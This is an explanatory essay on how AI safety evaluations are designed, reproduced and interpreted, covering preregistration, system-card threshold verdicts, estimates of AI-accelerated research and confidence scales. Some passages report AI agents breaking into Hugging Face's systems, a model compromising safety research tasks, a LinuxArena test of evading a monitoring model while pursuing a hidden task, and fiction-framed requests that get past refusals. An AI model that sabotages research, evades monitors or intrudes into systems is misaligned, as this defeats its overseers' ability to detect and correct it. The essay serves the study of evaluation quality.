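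Vaccaro's template also includes a question about how many prompts and models the researchers tried while designing the study. Trying 15 prompts is legitimate, but the researchers may have kept the one that gave the expected result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, likewise calls for evaluators to commit to hypotheses and decision criteria before the run.

Carro and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining their quality. They illustrate their own protocol, PREP-Eval, with five existing studies and a hypothetical one. These examples show that the protocol can describe quite different evaluations, but not that following it makes results more reliable.

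Preregistration works best if the data do not exist yet. Anyone can query a released model in minutes, so a researcher could run the test and see the result before registering the plan. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to prevent this. The researcher registers the experiment and a list of eligible model families, then runs the experiment on the first eligible model released afterwards, so it cannot have been tuned to that model.

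Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models had to identify AI-written peer reviews in a collection from 2020, when people presumably wrote all of them. In the other, models judged which of two days of eating had fewer calories, and the later day had fewer about half the time. The researchers ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and recorded which ones produced a false effect. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not do so on the next model about 73% of the time on each task. In the preregistered part of the study, the false effect did not carry over in six of seven cases.

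The calorie result is weaker than it looks. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect when a model chose the later day in at least 53% of 100 pairs. A model guessing at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so if the next model also guessed at random, it would fall short about 69% of the time even without tuning. The peer-review task is better evidence, because a model that makes no mistakes on it has a rate of zero. Seven preregistered cases are also very few.

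A developer deciding whether to release a model cannot wait for the next one. But it could get much the same protection by registering its requests, judge and release rule before it finishes training the final version.

### A trial with both kinds of result

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report confirmatory and exploratory results from the same uplift trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and frontier language models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

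The preregistered main outcome was success on all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not significant, but with so few successes, the estimate is imprecise. The interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have made success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than twice as likely.

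Because of the low success rates, Hong and colleagues then fitted an unplanned statistical model that combined evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The abstract labels this exploratory analysis as post hoc.

A reader could also easily pick out one striking number from the trial. When growing cells in culture, 69% of participants with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without (p-value 5.9%). Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 80% and 62.5% (p-value 2.5%). But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately. If language models made no difference on any task, the chance of at least one significant result would be up to about 19%. A correction for four tests would require a p-value below 1.25%.

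A biosecurity team should probably not ignore the 1.4 figure just because it is exploratory. Waiting for confirmation could allow harm if the danger is real, so an exploratory sign of danger may justify a larger trial or temporary safeguards. An exploratory sign of safety is a much weaker basis for action, especially if staff looked for it after a planned test went badly.

### METR's corrected graph

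In August 2025, METR corrected a graph that had made a small study look more certain than it was. In *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. It passed the projects' automated tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR staff also reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that none was good enough to merge without further work.

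The post originally showed the results in a bar chart with an interval of [0, 0], possibly because METR used the simple textbook formula. By the rule of three, a true success rate of about 20% could still produce 0 mergeable submissions in 15.

On 13 August, the day after the post's date, METR replaced the bar chart with a Sankey diagram whose band widths show how many runs had each outcome. METR explains in a changelog at the end of the post that the new figure gives more detail and context about the state of the evidence, and that the [0, 0] interval was wrong. Anyone who had saved the bar chart from METR's tweet would not have seen this note.

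The correction did not change the data or METR's main conclusion that automatic scoring can overestimate what agents achieve. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a "small set" of tasks on which the agent's code "very rarely passed manual review". That wording describes a result of 0 out of 15 better than an interval with no width does.

### Reproduction and replication

Preregistration makes a false result less likely, but other people still need to check the result. In a reproduction, they rerun the same materials, and in a replication, they test the same claim with new data or a new setup. To reproduce the 4%, an outside team would send the same 500 requests to the same model and use the same judge. To replicate it, the team might write 500 new requests of the same kind.

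Reproduction is good at finding mistakes. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) examined a benchmark that reported a comparison of Claude's behavior under two conditions. The audit found that the software had used the same third prompt for both. It also withdrew the benchmark's ranking of five models, partly because the surviving records did not show exactly which models had answered or whether all of them had received the same valid inputs.

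In 2018, Peter Henderson and colleagues showed that a reinforcement learning algorithm (one that learns by trial and error) could give clearly different results when only the random seed changed. The seed is the number that starts a computer's sequence of random choices. If results follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical run, so reporting only the best run exaggerates the algorithm's typical performance.

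In 2019 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, started a reproducibility programme, which Joelle Pineau and colleagues later described. It included a checklist for authors and a policy that encouraged them to submit their code. Reproducibility remained a problem, at least for benchmarks. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which 17 of 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run scripts for replicating their published results.

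Research on data leakage shows that working code can still produce incorrect results. Leakage gives a model information during training or testing that it would not have in real use. For example, the same patients may appear in both the training data and the test data. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields that use machine learning. The 2023 journal version gives 294 papers, also in 17 fields. The latest count, on Princeton University's web page of the same title, is 648 papers in 30 fields as of May 2024.

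The count of 648 includes only papers in which someone looked for errors and found them, so it does not show how common leakage is in science generally. Almost a quarter of the papers come from one review of legal research, which found problems in 156 of 171 papers. But the errors can be serious and impossible to find just by reading the paper, as they were in four papers on predicting civil wars. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected those errors, they found that the complex models did not perform substantively better than much older statistical methods.

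These cases also show why people disagree about the word "reproducible". Rerunning the civil war code would have given the published numbers, including the errors. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore call a result irreproducible if errors in the analysis change or challenge its findings, even if a rerun gives the same output. They add that an irreproducible result does not prove the claim wrong, because the claim might still be true for other reasons or in narrower circumstances.

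Leakage can affect safety tests too. If the developer's 500 requests had ended up in the new model's safety training, the model might refuse nearly all of them and still comply with slightly different ones. A rerun would give the same low compliance rate, but a replication with new requests could reveal the problem.

### Few checks on safety findings

Independent checks seem to be rare in alignment research. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. The 95% interval for the share of papers citing such a check is 0% to 27.8%, and Navaie was the only coder.

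Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in the field. The measure probably makes verification look somewhat rarer than it is, because a paper with a new finding can't cite a replication that nobody has had time to do. Counting later papers that test each finding would be a fairer check.

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) elicited the kinds of behaviour behind the incident from publicly available models in a simulated environment. They call this a reproduction, but it is closer to a replication because the models and setting differed from those in the incident.

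AI agents may greatly reduce the effort needed to replicate research. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes Faraday, an agent that replicated claims from a number of papers. Faraday also failed in several cases where its developers are confident that the original researchers worked rigorously and reported honestly. A failed replication by an agent is therefore weak evidence against a result until someone has checked the agent's work.

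### Papers about yesterday's models

A result can be reproducible and still mislead readers because it concerns an old model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. It measured how far the tested models trailed the best public model of the time on Epoch AI's index of general ability. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year.

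The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full text state when the researchers ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that give a date and test a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The typical gap could therefore be much smaller than 10 points, although these papers may be more careful in other ways and so may not represent the rest.

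Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general, beyond what was tested. In safety research, this could be dangerous because a reader who learns that an old model could not help with an attack might wrongly conclude that current models cannot either.

Gringras and Salahshoor preregistered their audit and report that the data did not adequately support one of their registered hypotheses. They did not rerun any of the evaluations on newer models, so their audit does not show how many of the papers' conclusions would change.

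### Results that outsiders cannot rerun

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders cannot independently reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some results depend on internal testing software or proprietary methods. Others need very large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic does not offer to the public.

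Simula studied the documents and did not test the models, so its finding means that outsiders lack what they need to reproduce the results, not that anyone tried and got different numbers. Simula also found similar practices across the industry, and judged that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI and Google did on comparisons with other models and on whether test material had leaked into training. When Simula published its analysis, Anthropic had shut down both models for all users because of a US export control directive, so the public could not have rerun any tests.

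Small errors in a card can also cause a reproduction to fail. Anthropic published the card on 9 June 2026 and corrected it two days later. One correction changed the setting for Fable 5's best score on Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated business, from "max effort" to "high effort". Anyone following the first version would have tried to reproduce that score with the wrong setting. Many scores are published without these settings.

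*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that safeguards caused Fable 5 to refuse some test questions or pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 passed about 8% of the tasks in its index to the older model. Evaluators had to choose between measuring Fable 5 alone and measuring what a user would get. On a test scored as a simple percentage, how evaluators treat 8% of the questions could change the result by up to 8 points, so they should choose in advance.

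An outside body with special access can provide some of the missing checks. Simula notes, for example, that the card includes tests by the UK institute, which found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula criticises Anthropic for reporting this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. The ratio alone does not show how serious the problem is, because a sevenfold rise could start from a very low rate.

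### When nobody can repeat the original test

An honest developer could report a result that no outsider can ever reproduce, so it might seem unfair to expect reproduction in this field. Developers retire models and sometimes change a model's behaviour without changing its name. They also have good reasons to keep some test requests secret, since requests about weapons could help an attacker and published requests may end up in training data.

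If a claim is supposed to hold for many models, researchers can replicate it on the ones that are available. For example, if a paper reports that requests phrased as fiction often get past refusals, anyone can write new requests of this kind and try them on current models. Thomas and colleagues treat the arrival of a new model as an advantage, because nobody can have tuned the experiment to it. But if the claim fails on the new model, the original finding may have been a fluke or true only of the old model.

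This reply does not help much with the 4% figure, which is a claim about one model. If another company's model complies with 9% of the same requests, the 4% could still be correct. Someone has to test the original model to check the figure, so the developer would need to keep that model available and give an outside team access. The developer could show the team its secret requests under a confidentiality agreement, as in proposed schemes for tiered disclosure. Or it could share only the written rules for composing requests and let the team write its own 500.

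The team's own requests would also show whether the 4% depended on the particular requests the developer's staff wrote. But the two scores would differ somewhat by chance. Even if the true rate is 4% for both sets, the team has about a 15% chance of getting 5% or more, and a gap of up to about 2.4 points between the scores would not be surprising. The developer and the team should agree beforehand on how large a gap would count as a failed replication.

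As Thomas and colleagues point out, a rerun on the same model may succeed even if the researcher searched for a prompt that gave the desired result. A successful rerun also does not show that the measure is valid. In METR's study, code that passed the automatic tests would probably pass them again, but METR estimated that the reviewed submissions in this group still needed an average of 26 minutes of human work before a project could use them. A hundred laboratories could likewise rerun the 500 requests and all get 4% without learning how often the model helps real fraudsters.

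## How safety reports turn measurements into conclusions

Even a figure that every laboratory can reproduce does not establish whether a model is safe to release. In the invented case, the developer's rule is to compare the 4% directly with 5%. Decisions about catastrophic misuse require more steps. The developer infers from test scores what the model can do, decides whether that ability crosses a capability threshold, judges whether the safeguards are strong enough, and then releases the model or holds it back.

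Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind this kind of reasoning. Three of the assumptions they name correspond to the first three steps below. The last step depends on a further assumption about the safeguards.

| Step | What the developer concludes | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Score to ability | The model can or cannot do work of this kind | The testers' elicitation was adequate |
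| Ability to threshold | The model is above or below a level of danger | The test tasks are good proxies for the dangerous work |
| Threshold to safeguards | These are the right safeguards | The threat models cover the ways harm could happen |
| Safeguards to release | The remaining risk is acceptable | The safeguards hold against real attackers, and someone has justified how much risk is acceptable |

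The 4% figure comes late in this chain because it concerns refusals, which are a safeguard. It provides no evidence about what the model could do for someone who got past them.

If each of the four assumptions independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 66%. The model might still be safe if one of them were false, but the tests would no longer be a good reason to think so.

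The assumptions also matter more when a report concludes that a model has not crossed a threshold. If testers fail to bring out the model's full ability, they may wrongly place it below the threshold, but they are unlikely to wrongly place it above. A report therefore needs more support to conclude that a threshold has not been crossed than to conclude that it has.

### A threshold treated as crossed

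Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains both verdicts. The two names refer to one model. Fable 5.1 is the public version, with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted users get Mythos 5.1.

The lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons concerns help for people with basic technical training. On two long tests of relevant planning, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above Anthropic's 0.80 mark for notable ability. On the virology test it scored 0.58, while human experts average 0.22. Anthropic concludes only that the model "may cross" the threshold, and writes that it is hard to be fully confident either way. It treats the model as if it had crossed the threshold, as it did with earlier models.

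This is a sensible way to handle doubt because it makes the first two assumptions in the table nearly irrelevant. If the developer already acts as though the danger were real, nobody has to show that the tests were good proxies. The conclusion then depends entirely on the safeguards, which include classifiers that screen conversations in real time, a bug bounty and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic believes these make the catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible". An outside reader who wants to question the release should therefore look at the evidence for the classifiers, not the virology scores.

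Other developers have reasoned in similar ways. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, while stating in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels so that it has time to prepare. It reported in its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that the model had reached the alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction.

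### A threshold ruled out by judgement

Anthropic's higher threshold is about new weapons. A model crosses it if the model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 does not cross it.

The automated tests did not lead to that conclusion. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied a test of designing and predicting biological sequences, which it had previously given to 57 people from the top of the US labour market. Mythos 5.1 scored above the 75th percentile of these people, the first of the test's two thresholds, and Anthropic writes that it matches the best of them. It also passed the threshold on a second test from Dyno. Anthropic calls such results necessary but insufficient signs of the ability it is worried about, so passing does not show that the model has that ability, although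 a low score could have ruled it out.

The verdict came mostly from experts who had worked with the model. They reported that it rarely had new ideas, went along with weak plans, sometimes misrepresented published findings and presented guesses as firm estimates. The biologists' median rating of 2 out of 4 is consistent with these reports, since a 2 means the model saves an expert time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given any model a 4, the level of a world-leading expert.

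All three chemists rated the model below the top level, which is all the conclusion needs, although their ratings ranged worryingly widely, from 0 to the level of a knowledgeable expert. Their disagreement would matter much more if the threshold were at 2. The ratings don't rule out that a more skilled user would have got more out of the model. Anthropic itself writes that getting the most scientific help from a model is difficult and error-prone even for experienced researchers.

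The experts also mostly used an earlier, helpful-only version of the model. Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat worse than the final model's, which would make the final model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic says this modestly lowers its confidence.

One exercise in the card gives contrary evidence. Five biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Two teams included experts on plant disease, and the other three had generalists. The graders could not reliably tell which teams had experts, and the best generalist team outscored one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The group that ran the exercise concluded that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise, and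 Anthropic agrees.

That is uncomfortably close to what the threshold describes. Five teams are very few, though, and the experts kept a small advantage because they noticed technical problems that the model missed. Every team also had the model, so the exercise cannot separate its help from the biologists' own skill. The task may have been one that good generalists can do. The result seems to me weaker evidence than the experts' combined reports, but it is a reason to regard "not crossed" as a judgement that other careful people could have made differently.

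The verdict had less practical effect than it might seem, because Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same expanded restrictions on biology research that it had chosen for Mythos 5. Those restrictions go beyond the ones on weaker models such as Opus 5, so some of the extra protection is already in place if the verdict is wrong.

### Doubt that counts in different directions

Anthropic does not always assume the worst when a result is uncertain. In a test of automated influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with a higher tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated (models score too near the top for it to separate them) and its targets were simulated people.

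Both objections are reasonable, but the virology tests also have weaknesses, and Anthropic still treated uncertain results from them as evidence of danger. A developer that can call a high score inconclusive after seeing it has the kind of freedom that preregistration is meant to limit.

A developer faces a similar choice when it judges its safeguards. In LinuxArena, a model tries to complete a hidden task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic had meanwhile strengthened its monitor. Mythos 5.1 evaded the new monitor in up to 22% of attempts, while Mythos Preview, with equally careful prompting, had evaded the old one in 15%. With reasoning switched on, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in only 13.9%. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 is not significantly better at undermining present oversight than Mythos Preview was when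 Anthropic deployed it. The comparison is useful, but it supports a conclusion of low risk only if Anthropic was right about the risk from Mythos Preview.

### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. In its April 2026 card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the second condition as compressing two years of progress into one. Mythos Preview was above the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed the gain to causes other than AI-accelerated research. It held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

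By September, the models had passed the best human results on many of the automated research tests, and Anthropic no longer ran those tests. It gave two main reasons for concluding that the threshold had not been crossed. Its staff had used Mythos 5.1 extensively and did not find it close to replacing them, and the company did not see a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. It added that its indicators lag, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent speed-up. Readers cannot check many of these indicators because Anthropic removed them from the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

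The private version was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public text described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private text, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An estimate this uncertain and this close to 2 does not show whether the true speed-up is above or below that threshold.

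The most thorough outside attempt to measure the speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times, and Brinsa reports that the team was not unanimous.

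The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many benchmark results into one score per model. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025 and got a ratio of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. As with METR's time horizons, the interval leaves out several sources of error. It covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. Other reasonable assumptions, for example about how task difficulty is distributed, gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4.

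In September, Anthropic had used the same index to argue that there was a single jump with Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looks only at public models could make this case, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out. METR included those models, dating each from the day most employees could use it, and found that they made a lasting change more plausible. This is a weaker claim than Mowshowitz's.

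### Speed-ups of different things

Much larger figures are also in circulation. They are compatible with a doubling because they measure something else.

In an Anthropic survey, technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. METR suspects this estimate was too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also treats the figure as very unlikely if it means AI is as valuable as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. By October, staff answering informal Slack polls with emoji put the speed-up from their best internal model at about 12 times. METR regards those polls as very loose evidence.

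A July research note by METR (2026) starts from the amount of code instead. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and their code output rises eightfold, a simple economic model predicts that their overall output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The factor falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. It could be lower still if AI writes longer code to do the same thing.

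Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why overall progress rises much less than researchers' speed. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If those two matter equally, her argument amounts roughly to

overall speed-up = *s*√*L* + (1 − *s*)

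Here *L* is how much faster researchers work, and *s* is the share of earlier progress that came from better methods. The formula assumes that computing power keeps growing at its old rate. If *s* is between a half and two-thirds, a fourfold gain in researchers' speed speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.7. Anthropic could therefore report a fourfold gain for its staff and less than a doubling in the company's rate of progress without contradicting itself. A twelvefold gain for staff would speed up overall progress by a factor of 2.2 to 2.6, or less once the easiest improvements are used up.

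| Figure | What it refers to | How it was obtained |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 times | Staff productivity with Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff survey |
| About 12 times | Staff speed with the best internal model, October 2026 | Informal Slack polls |
| 2.3 to 2.9 times | Researchers' overall output | METR's calculation from an eightfold rise in code |
| Just below 2 times | Overall pace of progress, August 2026 | Anthropic's private estimate |
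| 1.9 times | Growth of the benchmark index since October 2025 | METR's fit to Anthropic's models |
| 1.4 times | The same, with all developers' models | METR's alternative fit |

### Whether the threshold has been crossed

METR's finding does not directly contradict the September card, because it describes October and the two documents measure slightly different things. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the total pace is 1.9 times the old rate, AI's share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is less than a twofold acceleration "attributable to AI".

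Cotra instead reads Anthropic's policy as requiring overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. The whole 1.9 then counts toward the threshold, and she concludes that Anthropic has probably already crossed it. She works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, and had not seen the redacted evidence. She also reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

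The baseline is a weak point in her argument. As she describes it, the policy uses the fastest earlier rate as the baseline, but METR used an average over 19 months that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. A faster baseline would lower the ratio. METR's formal position is more cautious than hers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

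AP (2026) reported that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, omitting the original claim's restriction to well-specified tasks. Most readers will have seen this simpler version. It is unclear how much the acceleration extends to open-ended work, where a grader cannot easily check the answer.

### Do the reports support their conclusions?

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint, especially about biology and cybersecurity, was that the companies usually did not explain why their often strong-looking results meant the models were safe. He also argued that the companies elicited too little of their models' ability and published too little for outsiders to tell how much they had missed.

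The September 2026 card partly addresses this. Anthropic explains why strong scores did not settle the verdict on the higher weapons threshold and lists the weaknesses it considers disqualifying. But it set numerical cutoffs only for the automated tests, which did not decide the verdict. The verdict depended largely on expert reviews, and for those Anthropic published only a rating scale, so readers cannot tell how much better the experts' reports would have to be to change the verdict.

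METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and wrote that, based on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic's conclusion seems to have been right, but its report did not give readers enough reason to believe it. METR recommended larger staff surveys with more finely graded answers, and indicators that would give earlier warning.

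Developers deserve considerable credit for disclosing their doubts. Anthropic does so repeatedly, and in August it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". It also sets out the part of its Risk Report on misaligned models as eight numbered claims. One is that its threat modelling is sufficient, which is the kind of assumption Barnett and Thiergart want developers to declare. Another section lists ways the assessment could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

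Hedges are less useful when they don't affect the conclusion. In April, Anthropic was less confident than for any earlier model that it had not crossed the automated research threshold, and in August its confidence was again lower than in previous reports. Both times it still concluded that its models had not crossed the threshold. That may have been correct, but readers need to know how low Anthropic's confidence would have to fall before it treated this threshold as crossed, as it does the lower weapons threshold.

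External testing also has limits. Before the September release, METR had ten business days with the model, along with 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. It found the model very strong on tasks with clear feedback and below expert level on tasks that needed judgement, and thought the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic accurately describes these findings as consistent with its own assessment. But METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold, so its findings support the first step in the chain much more than the second.

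### What embedded evaluators may publish

Some evaluators now work inside AI companies, where they can see evidence that system cards leave out. How much this helps the public depends on what the evaluators are allowed to publish.

The earlier terms gave Anthropic a great deal of control. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but readers know this only because the reviewers disclosed it.

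In October 2026, Anthropic announced better terms for METR in *An update on independent evaluators*. A METR team now has access similar to that of an employee. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. The company argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but that evaluators can study the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions instead.

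In its November study, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in methods and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

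Disclosing the redactions shows readers where the argument has gaps, but not whether the hidden evidence would fill them. The public analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so they do not establish a doubling by themselves. Readers who accept METR's "about twice" are partly trusting METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

There are some grounds for that trust. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. But METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, so an evaluator inside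 a company may be unable to finish an inquiry.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter as much as a redaction if the report concerns a model about to be released.

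Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. Officials could then check whether the redacted evidence supports a doubling, without revealing that evidence to Anthropic's competitors.

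## Confidence labels and whether readers understand them

Readers who cannot see an evaluator's evidence have to rely on words such as "probably" and "plausible", which people understand differently. Climate scientists, intelligence agencies and medical researchers have tried to fix this by giving such words set meanings.

Their schemes separate how probable a claim is from how good the evidence for it is. Suppose one coin has come up heads in about half of 10,000 tosses, while another is bent and nobody has tossed it. Someone might reasonably give heads a 50% chance on the next toss of either coin. But 20 tosses of each could change the estimate for the bent coin a lot and would hardly change the estimate for the other.

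### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives the panel's writers one scale for confidence and another for likelihood.

To assign a confidence level, chapter authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". Confidence should rise with evidence and agreement, but there is no formula, so authors may choose different levels for the same combination of ratings. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they give the two ratings without a confidence level.

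Likelihood terms stand for ranges of probability. Authors should normally have high or very high confidence in a finding before they give its likelihood, and then they don't need to state the confidence level. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn against using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance, because readers could mistake it for a well-supported estimate of roughly even odds. Authors must write a "traceable account" of how they judged the evidence and agreement for every key finding.

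### The US intelligence standard

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the rules for analysis at US intelligence agencies in *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as ICD 203. ICD 203 also has seven likelihood terms, but several differ in meaning from the IPCC's.

| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
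| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an event with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". The ranges used in intelligence analysis meet only at their endpoints.

Under ICD 203, an analyst's confidence in a judgement may depend on the logic and evidence behind it, including the quantity and quality of sources, and on how well the analyst understands the topic. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

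ICD 203 does not define the confidence levels themselves. In a paper written in 2019 and released five years later, the National Intelligence University (2024) reports that most agencies use "high", "moderate" and "low" but disagree about the criteria. All of them give most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also consider how many assumptions the analysts made, how difficult the question was, or whether someone might be deceiving them.

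The paper gives an invented example of how the two scales interact. An analyst can sensibly write that one country will "probably" invade another and express moderate confidence in that judgement. But it makes no sense to write that the country will "almost certainly" invade and then express low confidence. The two scales measure different things, but weak evidence limits how extreme a probability an analyst can honestly give.

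### GRADE

Medical researchers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the evidence about a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. They report the size of the effect separately. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from other studies of treatments starts at low.

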